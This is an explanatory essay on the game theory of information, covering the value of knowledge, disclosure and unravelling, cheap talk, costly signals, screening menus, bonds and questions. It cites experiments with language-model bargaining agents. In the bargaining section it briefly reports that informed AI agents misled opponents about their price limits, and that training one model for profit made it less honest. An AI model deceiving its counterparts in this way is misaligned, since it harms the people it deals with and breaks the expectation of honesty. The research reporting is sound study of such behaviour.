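Suppose one player hides a coin showing heads or tails and another guesses which. One type of guesser gains 3 for guessing heads correctly and 2 for tails, and the other type gains 2 and 3. The first type is indifferent between its guesses if the coin shows heads 40% of the time, and the second if it shows heads 60% of the time. If the hider doesn't know the guesser's type and shows heads half the time, the first type always guesses heads and the second always guesses tails. The hider then has a reason to learn the type, because she could win every time by showing the side that type doesn't guess.

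But it can't be an equilibrium for both players always to look either. Each would then randomise so that the other is indifferent between actions. An indifferent player gains nothing from what she learns, so she would do better to avoid the cost of looking.

In equilibrium, players therefore look only some of the time. If the first player's preferences vary in a similar way, Gauer and Kuzmics's bounds imply that she looks between 20% and 60% of the time, however small the cost becomes. The lower bound holds because her frequency of heads must differ, on average, by 20 percentage points between the two types, and she can treat them differently only when she knows which one she is facing.

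Learning can be worth much more when the players may want the same thing. In another of their examples, a player may always prefer one action, always prefer the other, or want to match the opponent, each with probability 1/3. Both players always look if the cost is less than 1/9. This threshold is the chance that a player wants to match (1/3), times the chance that the opponent always prefers the action she would not have guessed (1/3), times the gain of 1.

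Gauer and Kuzmics also find that players with two actions each should first learn how the opponent ranks the outcomes, and often need not learn how strongly he prefers one to another. Similarly, the holder needs to know whether the counterpart would help her or take the plan, but how much an exploiter would enjoy taking it doesn't affect what she should do.

### When others think you know

Where information did harm, it was because of how other people reacted. This suggests that knowledge is harmless and that only being known to have it can hurt. Gauer and Kuzmics cite a 1991 proof by Abraham Neyman that supports this. If a player happens to receive better information and the others' behaviour cannot depend on it, she never does worse, because she is effectively a lone decision maker and Blackwell's argument applies.

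In the farmers example, suspicion can do harm even when it is mistaken. Suppose the second farmer thinks there is a chance q that the first has secretly seen the forecast. An informed farmer would agree to share only if the storm were going to hit his own crop. So when the first farmer agrees, the second should raise his probability that his own crop is safe to 1/(2 − q), by Bayes' rule. Refusing to share is then worth 10/(2 − q) to him and sharing is worth 7.07, so he refuses if q is above about 0.59.

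If the suspicion is weaker than that, a farmer who has seen the forecast shares when his crop will fail and refuses when it is safe, and he expects (10 + 7.07)/2 ≈ 8.54. If the suspicion is stronger, a farmer who has seen nothing loses his insurance along with everyone else and expects 5. Avoiding forecasts doesn't solve his problem unless his neighbour can see that he has avoided them. The online course Game Theory 101 similarly explains that ignorance can make a promise to cooperate credible, and that a player who might have private information loses that credibility.

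Neyman's result also assumes that the informed player makes the best use of what she knows. Recent experiments with AI agents suggest that this assumption can fail.

### Bargaining agents that lose by being informed

In *Used Car Salesbots*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over ten cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each seller had a lowest acceptable price and each buyer had a highest one. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal was always possible. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

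There were four conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the seller knew both, only the buyer knew both, or each knew only its own limit and the range of the other's. Each of five models played against a copy of itself 80 times in each condition. Theory predicts that when only one agent knows both limits, it will take most of the surplus, which is the gap between the limits.

The opposite happened with all five models. The uninformed side won between 58% and 70% of the surplus. The results also allow a direct estimate of the information's value. The table gives each side's share of the surplus when neither side knew the other's limit and when only that side did.

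| Model | Seller, neither informed | Seller, alone informed | Buyer, neither informed | Buyer, alone informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 29% | 53% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 28% | 52% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 33% | 49% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 41% | 44% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 42% | 40% | 35% |

In all ten comparisons, learning the other side's limit cost the agent between 6 and 21 percentage points.

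Miceli-Barone and colleagues offer two explanations. Uninformed agents opened near the end of the other side's range that was best for themselves, and in about two-thirds of trials the other side could not accept that offer. They then conceded more than agents that knew both limits on both sides, but still finished ahead. Their ignorance worked like a commitment to a tough position, as it did for Schelling's parachutist. Informed agents opened less aggressively and conceded more, as if knowing that a deal was possible made them settle for it. They also misled their opponents about their own limits, but this did not get them a better price.

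When neither side is informed, both base their opening offers on their estimates, so the losses in the table seem to come mainly from the informed agents' softer bargaining. An informed agent could have ignored the other side's limit and bargained as before. Information can therefore hurt a player through the player's own mistakes as well as through other players' reactions.

The effect may be specific to this setting. Every model played only against itself, and the ranges always met at a single price. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did not show the effect. Training that model to maximise its profit as the buyer, when only the buyer knew both limits, raised its share of the surplus by 34 to 37 points and also made it less honest.

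### How much to tell trading agents

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) took up a separate question in *Who Should Know What*, testing ten language models to see whether a group does better when its members know more about one another. Most of the experiments paired copies of the same model, and both sides received the same kind of information. In one setting, two agents traded quantities of two goods. Each knew how much it valued its own goods, and in some runs it also learned how the other agent ranked the goods or exactly how much the other valued them.

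The rankings were often enough. With exact values instead of rankings, total gains fell from 98% to 91% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol but rose from 72% to 86% for Claude Sonnet 5. Erdogan and colleagues distinguish between using information to find a good trade and using it to claim more of the gains. In markets that gave the second agent more room to exploit the first, exact values led GPT-6 Sol to make more than twice as many counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but shrank the total. The second agent gained 11 points and the first lost 22.5.

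Exact information did the most harm in auctions, where three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without discussion. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 95% of the possible gains when agents knew only how the others ranked, and 64% when they knew everyone's exact values and costs. Grok 4.7's share fell from 97% to 62%. The submitted prices still paired buyers and sellers who would have gained from trading, but sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so many pairs failed to agree.

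The value of information also depends on who moves first. Erdogan and colleagues had agents bargain over a single good with only one offer and one reply. When GPT-5.1 played the seller and made the offer, exact information raised its share of the gains from 69% to 97%. When it had to reply instead, its share fell from 27% to 0.4%. Longer conversations reduced the gap between making the offer and replying for most models.

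More detail becomes more useful when good trades are harder to find. With ten goods instead of two, nine of the ten models achieved higher total gains with exact values than with rankings, and the tenth did about the same. It also matters who receives the detail. In the markets where agents negotiating directly did better with rankings, a mediator that knew the exact values and proposed trades to maximise the total gain achieved results close to the best possible.

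## Deciding whether to stay silent, prove something or send a costly signal

A player with private information can stay silent, show evidence that the other side can check, make a claim that nobody can check, or send a costly signal, meaning an action that would not be worthwhile for other types. Game theorists call this player the sender and the player who draws conclusions and acts on them the receiver. In the running case either player can be the sender, because the counterpart knows whether he is a partner and the holder knows how good her plan is.

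### Why silence gives information away

A sender often can't hide bad news by saying nothing. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains why with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He can write anything on the label as long as it is true. If he writes nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples in it would have written "at least three". For the same reason, buyers should read "at least six" as exactly six.

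Suppose that a product's quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay 0.5, so sellers with a quality above 0.5 would rather prove it. Once they do, the silent sellers have an average quality of 0.25, and those above 0.25 want to prove theirs too. The average keeps halving until only the worst seller has no reason to prove its quality. Economists call this unravelling.

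*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) gives a proof that doesn't depend on these rounds. Any seller can prove his exact quality, so in equilibrium nobody accepts less than his product is worth. Buyers judge correctly on average, so the average price equals the average worth of the products. If one seller got more than his product was worth, another would have to get less, which none would accept. Each seller therefore gets exactly what his product is worth and gains nothing by hiding the facts.

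The argument relies on six assumptions:

1. The receiver can check the evidence, so a sender can withhold facts but cannot lie.
2. Showing the evidence costs nothing.
3. The receiver knows that the sender has the evidence.
4. The receiver understands why a sender would keep quiet.
5. The sender gains from any improvement in the receiver's opinion.
6. Nobody else who sees the evidence can hurt the sender.

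Grossman concluded that where evidence is free to show and check, even a monopolist who will never meet his customers again discloses everything. A law requiring disclosure would then add nothing to a law against lying.

Milgrom pointed out that the receiver must, in effect, be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller then reports his most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst of those he reported. She is right on average, but if she can take in only three test results, for example, she can't tell apart two sellers whose best three are the same and whose others are very different.

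### When proof costs something

The economists Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia studied what happens when proof has a cost, c. Take the sellers with qualities between 0 and 1 again. A seller of quality x ends up with x − c if he proves it. If those below some threshold T keep quiet, buyers pay T/2 for a silent seller's product. The seller exactly at T must be indifferent between the two, so

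T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

If proof costs 0.1, sellers with quality below 0.2 stay silent and get 0.1. If it costs 0.5 or more, nobody proves anything, because even the best seller would keep at most 0.5 after paying for proof, and everyone gets 0.5 by staying silent. The cost c is the total loss the holder expects from showing the evidence.

Proof also makes sellers worse off as a group. Buyers pay 0.5 on average whether or not sellers prove their quality. When proof costs 0.1, the 80% of sellers who use it each pay that amount, a loss of 0.08 averaged over all sellers. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* points out that a seller who does not yet know his quality would therefore like to promise never to disclose it. Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is good for society and that the government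 should subsidise sales without disclosure. Jovanovic warned that these results seemed to depend on special features of his model, particularly the assumption that nobody can lie.

Even when disclosure is costly, everyone may still disclose if the cost never exceeds the value of what the sender has to show, as Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show in *Random Disclosure Costs*. Suppose that quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that proof costs each seller 40% of his quality, so he keeps 0.6x. If buyers paid a price P for a silent seller's product, sellers with 0.6x below P would stay silent, and their average quality would be at most P/1.2. This is less than P, so buyers would overpay at any positive price, and the price would have to fall to zero. Every seller therefore proves his quality, and sellers keep 0.3 on average instead of the 0.5 they would have had if all had stayed silent.

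If proof costs 60% of the quality, there are two equilibria. In one, buyers assume that silent sellers have worthless products, so every seller pays for proof. In the other, every seller stays silent and gets 0.5, because even the best seller would keep only 0.4 after paying for proof. Bertomeu and colleagues expect the silent equilibrium to prevail. A seller could suggest that buyers treat silence as a sign of average quality, and buyers have reason to accept this because all sellers would gain from it.

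The cost of disclosing may also vary with what the sender has to hide, as it did for the wealthier people in Lin's privacy experiment. In that case, others can infer less from silence.

A sender gains little by proving a fact that is only slightly better than the next worse one. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models senders who hold exact observations of a changing situation and differ only in how old the observations are. Suppose an observation loses half its remaining value each day. The difference between a one-day-old and a two-day-old observation is then a quarter of the original value, but the difference between ten and eleven days is about a two-thousandth. Once an observation is old enough, any cost of certifying its date exceeds the gain, so senders certify fresh observations and stay silent about stale ones.

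### When the sender may have nothing to show

Sometimes disclosure is free but the receiver can't be sure that the sender has any evidence. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains why managers withhold information, such as annual earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings, by arguing that a manager with bad news can pass for one who knows nothing.

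Suppose that a sender lacks evidence with probability q and cannot prove that he lacks it. Senders who have evidence keep quiet if their quality is below T. The silent group then contains people with nothing to show, whose quality averages 0.5, and people hiding bad news, whose quality averages T/2. The sender at T is indifferent if his quality equals the average of the whole group:

T = [0.5q + (1 − q)T²/2] / [q + (1 − q)T], which gives T = √q / (1 + √q).

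If q is 0.25, T is one third. A quarter of all senders have nothing to show and another quarter are hiding something, so the receiver should estimate a silent sender's quality at one third.

Even slight doubt about whether a sender has evidence allows a lot of silence. If only one sender in a hundred lacks evidence, those in the bottom 9% can still hide theirs. Doubt and a disclosure cost together allow more silence than either does alone. If a quarter of senders lack evidence (q = 0.25) and the disclosure cost is 0.1, the formula from Bertomeu and colleagues for the combined case gives a threshold of about 0.44, below which senders stay silent. The threshold is 0.33 with the doubt alone and 0.2 with the cost alone.

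This kind of silence hurts honest people who have nothing to show. Suppose half of all partners in the running case can produce a checkable record of past projects, and no exploiter can. The holder shares with anyone who produces one. Of all counterparts, 15% are partners without a record and 70% are exploiters, so her estimate that a silent counterpart is a partner falls from 0.3 to about 0.18. A partner without a record is further from her threshold than before records existed.

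To interpret someone's silence, a receiver should ask whether that person certainly has the information. Smith gives the example of firms that redact parts of contracts they have to file with the American securities regulator. The firms obviously know what the contracts contain, so disclosure costs are a more likely explanation than a lack of information. A biotechnology firm that has said nothing about a clinical trial may have no results yet. If a successful trial would give the firm a monopoly, the firm would also lose little by revealing a success, so doubt about whether it has results explains more of its silence.

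Real managers also volunteer bad news more often than the simple models predict. Smith suggests that they may want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits if they disclose it late. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts and found that the cost of disclosing was high on average but varied widely between managers. If only the manager knows this cost, investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or a high cost of disclosing.

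### How people read silence

Receivers must also be sceptical enough about silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory game where senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. They withheld more when they expected receivers to think well of silence, and these expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information.

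Suppose a share s of buyers are naive and pay 0.5 for a silent seller's product, while the rest pay T/2, the true average quality of sellers who stay silent when their quality is below T. A seller who doesn't know which kind of buyer he will meet stays silent if his quality is below s/(1 + s). If a quarter of buyers are naive, sellers below 0.2 stay silent, just as they would if no buyers were naive and proof cost 0.1.

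The experiment suggests that staying silent about bad news works better on strangers who are meeting this kind of silence for the first time than on professionals who see it every day. The laboratory game was also an easy case for receivers, because they knew there was something to reveal. A receiver who does not know what the sender could have disclosed has even less reason to be suspicious.

### Decisions with only two outcomes

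Unravelling can also stop early if the receiver has few possible responses. For such games, *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) identifies conditions under which a sender who can only show or withhold true facts does as well as one who can commit to a disclosure rule in advance.

For example, suppose an employer will hire anyone whose expected quality is at least 0.6, and applicants' qualities are again equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If every applicant above 0.2 proves only that they are above 0.2, their average quality is 0.6, so the employer hires them all. The best applicants have no reason to prove more, because they already have the job. No disclosure rule could get more applicants hired, because any larger group would have an average below 0.6. Sellers whose price rises with the buyer's opinion can't pool in this way, because the best sellers would prove their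 quality to get a higher price.

Also, the holder can only share or keep silent. Once a counterpart has convinced her, he gains nothing from revealing more about himself, so she shouldn't read much into his silence after that.

### Claims that nobody can check

Cheap talk can work if the two sides want similar things. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The sender knows a number between 0 and 1, and the receiver wants to choose an action that matches it. The sender wants the action to be higher than the number by a small amount b, which both sides know. For instance, a department head might know how much money a project needs and want slightly more.

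If the receiver believed exact figures, the sender would always add b to his number, so exact figures can't be credible, though vague statements can. If b is 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the sender says "low" for numbers below 0.3 and "high" for those above. The receiver responds with the average of the range indicated, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so he is indifferent between them. Senders with lower numbers prefer the response to "low" and those with higher numbers prefer the response to "high", so none of them has a reason to lie.

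The closer the sender's and receiver's interests, the more detailed the talk can be. Three different messages are possible only if b, the gap between their interests, is less than 1/12, and if b is 1/4 or more, the sender can't convey anything. Even when informative talk is possible, there is always another equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the sender, who therefore has no reason to say anything meaningful.

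Talk is useless when every type of counterpart wants the same response from the holder. An untrustworthy counterpart, for example, will also say he is trustworthy. Similarly, if some unverifiable phrase raised the price sellers got, they would all use it and it would stop working. The holder can still learn from talk when lying would gain the counterpart nothing, such as when he says which day suits him for a meeting. In a negotiation, a buyer will understate how much he would pay for a single item, but he may truthfully say which of two items he prefers if his answer won't raise the price.

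### Signals that other types would not copy

If a sender can't prove a fact and talk isn't credible, he may be able to signal it by doing something that is worthwhile only if the fact is true. Michael Spence introduced this idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as the example. Suppose a low-ability worker produces 1 and a high-ability worker produces 2. Education doesn't make either more productive, but e units of it cost the low-ability worker e and the high-ability worker only e/2, perhaps because she finds studying easier.

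Employers believe that anyone with at least e* of education has high ability, and they pay each worker what they think that worker produces. Workers therefore choose either 0 or e*. The low type chooses 0 if 1 is at least 2 − e*, so e* must be at least 1. The high type chooses e* if 2 − e*/2 is at least 1, so e* can be at most 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the types, and the employers' beliefs turn out to be correct.

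If nobody could signal, employers would pay everyone the average product, which is 1 plus the share of high types. The table shows each type's wage minus its cost of education.

| Situation | Low type | High type |
|---|---|---|
| No signal, 30% high types | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| No signal, 60% high types | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Signal with e* = 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Signal with e* = 2 | 1 | 1 |

The low type always does worse when signalling is possible. The high type also does worse if more than half of workers are high types, even at the lowest education requirement that separates the two types. She signals anyway because, once employers expect it, a worker without education gets only 1. If the requirement is 2, she gains nothing from being recognised as a high type.

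In the running case, a partner can use his larger gain as a signal. Suppose the counterpart can visibly spend money that he won't get back, for example on a long journey to meet the holder. An exploiter gains 6 from seeing the plan and a partner gains 10, so an exploiter would never spend more than 6 to see it. If the holder shares only with people who have spent slightly more than 6, only partners will spend that much. A partner is left with almost 4, and the holder gains 3 on average, the full value of knowing the counterpart's type. The spending costs both types the same, so the signal works only because partners have more to gain. If exploiters also gained 10, no amount of spending would separate the two types.

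If the chance of facing a partner had been above 0.375 at the start, the holder would have shared without any signal and the partner would have kept his whole 10. Like Spence's high type, the partner sends a costly signal only because the group he belongs to has a bad reputation.

Some signals waste no money. Grossman considered a seller who can't prove his product's quality but can offer a warranty. Suppose a machine is worth 100 to the buyer if it works and nothing if it breaks. A good seller's machine works 90% of the time and a bad seller's 50%. If the seller charges 100 and promises a full refund for a breakdown, the buyer breaks even either way, so she doesn't need to know the quality. The good seller earns 90 on average and the bad one 50.

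Suppose a seller asks for 85 with no warranty. A good seller would earn less this way than with the warranty, and a bad seller would earn more, so the buyer should conclude that the seller is bad and refuse. Grossman's lawyer, who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss, offers a partial warranty of the same kind. The method works only if both sides can observe the outcome afterwards, and it assumes that the buyer can't cause the breakdown through carelessness.

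### What an unexpected action means

Spence's model has many equilibria because they depend on what employers believe about workers who choose an education level that nobody chooses in equilibrium. Suppose that e* is 2 and a worker chooses an education of 1.2. If employers consider her a low type, she is paid 1 and regrets the effort, so nobody tries it. Bayes' rule doesn't rule out this belief, since no worker chooses 1.2 in equilibrium.

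Cho and Kreps's argument about the economics haters, known as the intuitive criterion, does rule it out. The receiver should assign zero probability to any type that would lose by taking the unexpected action even if she drew the most flattering conclusion from it. A low type with an education of 1.2 would get at most 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, less than the 1 he gets by doing nothing, while a high type could get 1.4. Employers should therefore conclude that a worker with an education of 1.2 is a high type. The same reasoning undermines any requirement above 1, so only the lowest separating requirement survives.

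The criterion also removes the equilibria in which nobody signals. Suppose 60% of workers are high types and all workers get 1.6 without education. With an education of 0.5, a low type would end up with at most 1.5, while a high type could end up with 1.75, so a worker who gets that education can't be a low type. If employers accept this, some high types will get the education, and employers will think less of workers without it.

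A well-known objection to this step is usually credited to the economist Joseph Stiglitz. If employers expect high types to get the education, they should also conclude that workers without it are low types and pay them 1. Low types would then want the education too, since it would leave them with 1.5. An education of 0.5 therefore proves nothing, so employers should go on paying 1.6 to workers who have it, and a high type who spent 0.25 on it would regret it. On this view, everyone can carry on without signals. The criterion is more convincing in the running case. If nobody is expected to spend anything and the holder shares with no one, a counterpart who spends 7 must be a partner, because an exploiter would lose at least 1 by doing so. The objection fails here because an exploiter who spends nothing still gets 0, so he has no reason to copy the partner.

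Bertomeu and colleagues show that sellers may waste all they would earn because of what buyers would believe if they spent less. Suppose proving quality costs 0.1, and a seller can instead publicly waste any sum he likes. In one equilibrium, sellers below 0.1 each waste exactly what their product is worth, buyers infer the quality from the sum, and all other sellers pay for proof. Every seller's quality is revealed, but those below 0.1 end up with nothing, although they would have had 0.1 each if buyers had accepted silence. Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that managers would naturally settle on this outcome.

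### Unintended audiences

People other than the receiver often see what a sender does. Smith describes firms whose investors and competitors see the same announcement. Good news about the firm alone, such as lower production costs, may discourage competitors as well as please investors, so the firm has two reasons to disclose it. News that demand for the whole industry is growing may please investors but also attract new competitors.

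In a 1990 model by Wagenhofer, which Smith summarises, a firm in this position discloses only moderately good news. Suppose firms' qualities lie between 0 and 1, like the sellers' qualities, and an outsider enters the market if he believes a firm's quality is 0.8 or more. His entry lowers the firm's value by 0.6. Firms above 0.8 keep quiet, because disclosing would leave them with 0.4 at most. Firms below about 0.43 also keep quiet, as they did when the sender might have had no evidence. The average quality of all silent firms is 0.43, so the outsider stays away from them. Only firms between 0.43 and 0.8 disclose. Nearly a third of the silent firms have qualities above 0.8, so investors who took silence for bad news would be wrong about them.

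The cost of being seen can also determine whether a signal works. Suppose that in Spence's example a rival imposes an extra cost r on any educated worker. The low type then has less reason to copy the signal, so an education level of 1 − r is enough to deter him. The high type still ends up worse off. If r is 0.5, the smallest signal that works leaves her with 1.25 instead of 1.5. If r is more than 1, nobody signals.

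A rival who harms only real high types does more damage to the signal, because the threat doesn't deter imitators. Deterring the low type still takes an education of at least 1, but the high type will accept no more than 2 − 2r, so the signal stops working once r exceeds 0.5. The holder has this problem if she proves her plan's value to possible partners, because thieves only want plans worth stealing.

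The counterpart's spending can also reveal her expectations. Anyone who sees a stranger spend more than 6 for the chance to see a plan learns that he expects it to be worth more than 6. The counterpart might prefer a signal that only she can see, although a private signal is no use if she also wants to impress others.

AI agents have trouble hiding information from unintended audiences. In the Chameleon game, every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word, and the chameleon tries to blend in. Each player gives a clue. A good clue shows the others that the player knows the word without helping the chameleon guess it. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) tested language models, including GPT-5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, in this game. The agents that knew the word could often identify the chameleon, but they won fewer than 6% of their games, except when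 Qwen3 played both sides. Their clues were so informative that the chameleon could usually infer the word. GPT-5 was the best at identifying chameleons and the best of the GPT models at guessing the word after being caught as the chameleon.

The clue works like one of Spence's signals, because it is easy for a player who knows the word and hard for one who doesn't. The agents signalled more clearly than they needed to. A sender with a hostile audience should stop as soon as the intended receiver is convinced, and the holder's counterpart needs only a chance of 0.375, not certainty.

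### Choosing between them

The choice depends first on whether the receiver can check the fact, and then on what she would conclude if the sender did nothing. If she would already do what the sender wants, he should usually stay silent. The exception is when he expects other senders to start proving or signalling, because his silence will then count against him.

| Option | When it suits the sender | What can go wrong |
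|---|---|---|
| Silence | The receiver thinks well enough of him already, may believe he has nothing to show, or knows that disclosure would be expensive for anyone | A sceptical receiver assumes the worst, and honest senders without evidence look like those hiding something |
| Proof | The evidence is cheap to show and check, and his quality is above the threshold at which silence pays | Others can use what he shows, and he may have to disclose more next time |
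| Talk | He and the receiver want similar outcomes, or a lie about this particular point would gain him nothing | The receiver ignores it if every type would say the same |
| Costly signal | He can't prove the fact, the receiver would otherwise turn him down, and other types would pay more for the signal or gain less from it | He may spend more than recognition is worth, and the signal may attract people he wanted to avoid |

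## Asking and testing others, and what the question gives away

A player can learn about a stranger by screening him, which means moving first and offering a set of terms from which different types will choose differently. She doesn't have to wait for him to prove or signal anything, and screening works even if he would lie when asked directly, because she learns from what he chooses.

### Building a menu

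Suppose a firm sells a program in a full and a basic version, and copies cost it nothing. Half of its customers are keen and half are casual, but it can't tell which are which. The table shows how much each version is worth to each group.

| | Full version | Basic version |
|---|---|---|
| Keen customer | 10 | 6 |
| Casual customer | 5 | 4 |

If the firm could recognise each customer, it would charge keen ones 10 and casual ones 5 for the full version and earn 7.5 on average. If it sells only the full version at a single price, it earns 5 on average, whether it charges everyone 5 or charges 10 and loses the casual customers.

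The firm can do better with a menu. It offers the basic version at 4, the most a casual customer would pay. A keen customer could buy this and gain 6 − 4 = 2, so he will choose the full version only if he gains at least 2 from it. The firm can therefore charge at most 8 for the full version. A casual customer would lose 3 by buying the full version at that price, so he stays with the basic one. Economists call such a menu incentive compatible because no type of customer gains by choosing the offer intended for another.

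The firm now earns 6 on average. Each keen customer keeps 2, an information rent he gets only because the firm can't see his type. Casual customers get no rent, because pretending to be keen would gain them nothing.

The firm can shrink the rent by making the basic version worse. Suppose it removes features until that version is worth 3.5 to a keen customer and 3 to a casual one. The rent falls to 0.5, the price of the full version rises to 9.5, and the firm earns 6.25 on average, although half its customers now have a worse product.

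### Insurance for good and bad risks

Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz applied this reasoning to competing insurers in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976). Suppose every driver has wealth of 100, an accident costs 64, and utility is the square root of wealth. High-risk drivers have an accident half the time and low-risk drivers a quarter of the time. Insurers can't tell the two groups apart, and competition pushes the price of each policy down to what it costs the insurer on average.

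Full cover would then cost a high-risk driver 32 and a low-risk driver 16. But if insurers offered both policies, everybody would buy the cheaper one and insurers would lose money on it. The policy for low-risk drivers must therefore cover so little that high-risk drivers don't want it. A policy that pays out 10 for a premium of 2.5 would give a high-risk driver an expected utility of 8.235, just below the 8.246 he gets from full cover at 32. If it paid out more than about 10.5 at the same premium rate, he would switch, so low-risk drivers can insure only about a sixth of their loss.

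Unlike the software firm, these insurers leave no rent to anyone, and the screening makes low-risk drivers worse off. Fairly priced full cover would be worth 3 more to them than no insurance, while the small policy is worth only about 1 more. High-risk drivers gain nothing, since they get the same policy as they would if everyone knew their type.

If an insurer sold everybody one policy at the average cost, a rival could offer slightly less cover at a lower price, which would attract only the low-risk drivers and leave the first insurer with the high-risk ones. Separate policies can fail too. If only a tenth of drivers are high-risk, full cover at the average cost of 17.6 leaves everyone with 82.4, which both types prefer to the separate policies. An insurer could profit by offering something close to this, but a rival could then take away its low-risk drivers. Rothschild and Stiglitz concluded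 that such a market may have no equilibrium.

### A bond against misuse

Reduced insurance cover hurts low-risk customers too, though less than it hurts high-risk ones. The holder of a plan can find a test that does less harm to good partners, because an exploiter differs from a partner in what he does later. She can offer to show her plan to anyone who deposits a bond, which he forfeits if she detects misuse.

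Suppose she would detect misuse 60% of the time. An exploiter gains 6 from the plan and loses the bond with probability 0.6, so he has nothing to gain once the bond reaches 10. A partner gets the bond back and loses only the cost of tying up the money. If that is 5% of the bond, he ends up with 9.5 instead of 10. The holder expects 3, the same as with a costly signal, but a costly signal would leave a partner with less than 4.

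A smaller bond can also help, as long as she keeps what exploiters forfeit. With a bond of 5, exploiters still accept, but she recovers an average of 3 from each, which cuts her loss from 6 to 3. Sharing is then worth 3 − 0.7 × 3 = 0.9.

She could instead charge a fee of slightly more than 6 and keep it. This would deter exploiters even if she could not detect them. But a counterpart who has not seen the plan should be suspicious of such a fee, because someone with a worthless plan would also like to collect it. A fee, like a costly signal, fails if exploiters gain as much as partners do, but a bond can still work in that case. If an exploiter gained 12, a bond of 20 would deter him and cost a partner only 1.

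The bond has to grow as detection gets worse. If she detects only one misuse in ten, she needs a bond of 60, and many partners won't have that much. If she also wrongly accuses one partner in twenty, a partner loses 3 on average from false accusations and another 3 from tying up the money, and keeps only 4 of his 10.

He also has to trust her, because she could keep the bond by inventing an accusation. An independent judge would reduce this risk. Anyone who hears that she wants a bond of 10 and expects to catch 60% of misuse can work out that she thinks the plan is worth about 6 to a thief.

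### Simply asking

Asking a question is easier than offering a menu. If the holder asks a counterpart whether he is trustworthy, the answer would be only cheap talk, but the counterpart may answer honestly if asked what he needs, particularly if he can't lie about it.

Gal, D'souza and colleagues (2009), in *The Effects of Goal Revelation on Computer-Mediated Negotiation*, tested such questions in a computer game. Two players each had a piece on a board of coloured squares and a goal square that the other could not see. Each started with seven coloured chips, gave up a chip of the matching colour for every square he crossed, and earned 100 points for reaching the goal and 10 for each chip left over. At least one player always needed the other's chips, so they took turns to propose exchanges. In one version of the game, a player who received an offer could ask the proposer for his goal. The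 proposer could then make a new offer or reveal his goal, but he could not lie about it because the software displayed the true one.

Twelve people played with questions and ten without, and the analysis compares the same 65 games under both sets of rules. Players revealed their goals in response to 76% of requests. With questions allowed, 47 games ended in agreement, against 38 without. In games where somebody revealed a goal, the revealers gained 41 points on average compared with having no deal, while players in the same positions without questions gained 23. The people who asked gained about the same either way, 8 points with questions and 9 without.

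The evidence is thin because only 22 people took part and each played many games. The revealers' extra 18 points also had a t-statistic of 1.7, which reaches the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test.

The askers also had little reason to exploit anyone. Of the 35 players who revealed a goal, 27 could not reach it alone, while 24 of the 35 askers who got an answer could have reached their own goals without help. In games where a goal was revealed, the players who needed no help averaged 9 points less than if they had made no deal, so they were in effect giving chips away rather than exploiting the answers.

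Asking a question was risky for the asker too, since he had to leave the current offer unaccepted and the next one might be worse. Dsouza, Gal and colleagues (2013), in *Reasoning about Goal Revelation in Human Negotiation*, used the same experiment to work out when to take this risk. Their rule compares the current offer with the average value of the next one, given the chance that the other player answers. A program following the rule doesn't ask if that chance is below 44%. In simulations, askers lost 5.0 points on average by following the rule and 6.4 by behaving as people did, so the improvement was small.

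People may reveal less when nobody asks. *A Study of Computational and Human Strategies in Revelation Games* (Peled, Gal and Kraus, 2011) describes a related game in which each player decided before the bargaining whether to show the other his true goal. Only 37% to 46% of people did so, depending on their position. The games also differed in other ways, so being asked may explain only part of the gap.

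Peled and colleagues also built a program that bargained using a model of how people respond to offers. On one board, a version that hid its own goal asked for 125 points if the person had revealed a goal and 115 if not, so it took advantage of people's openness. Its offers were still more generous than those people made to one another, averaging 120 points in the first round compared with 96. The program scored 114 when it revealed its own goal and 118 when it hid it, which is not a significant difference.

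### Choosing how precise a question should be

In the first of these experiments, every player had the same button for asking, so pressing it gave away little about a player's plans. But the holder has to word her own questions, and an exploiter may work out the plan from them even if she then turns him away.

Suppose a question catches a share c of exploiters, passes every partner, and allows an exploiter to guess the plan with probability g. The exploiters she fails to catch see the plan anyway, so the guess matters only for those she catches. Her expected payoff is

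0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 6 × [(1 − c) + c × g].

The table applies this to three questions, with invented probabilities.

| Question | Exploiters caught | Chance of guessing the plan | Value without leakage | Value with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has worked with you before? | 50% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.69 |
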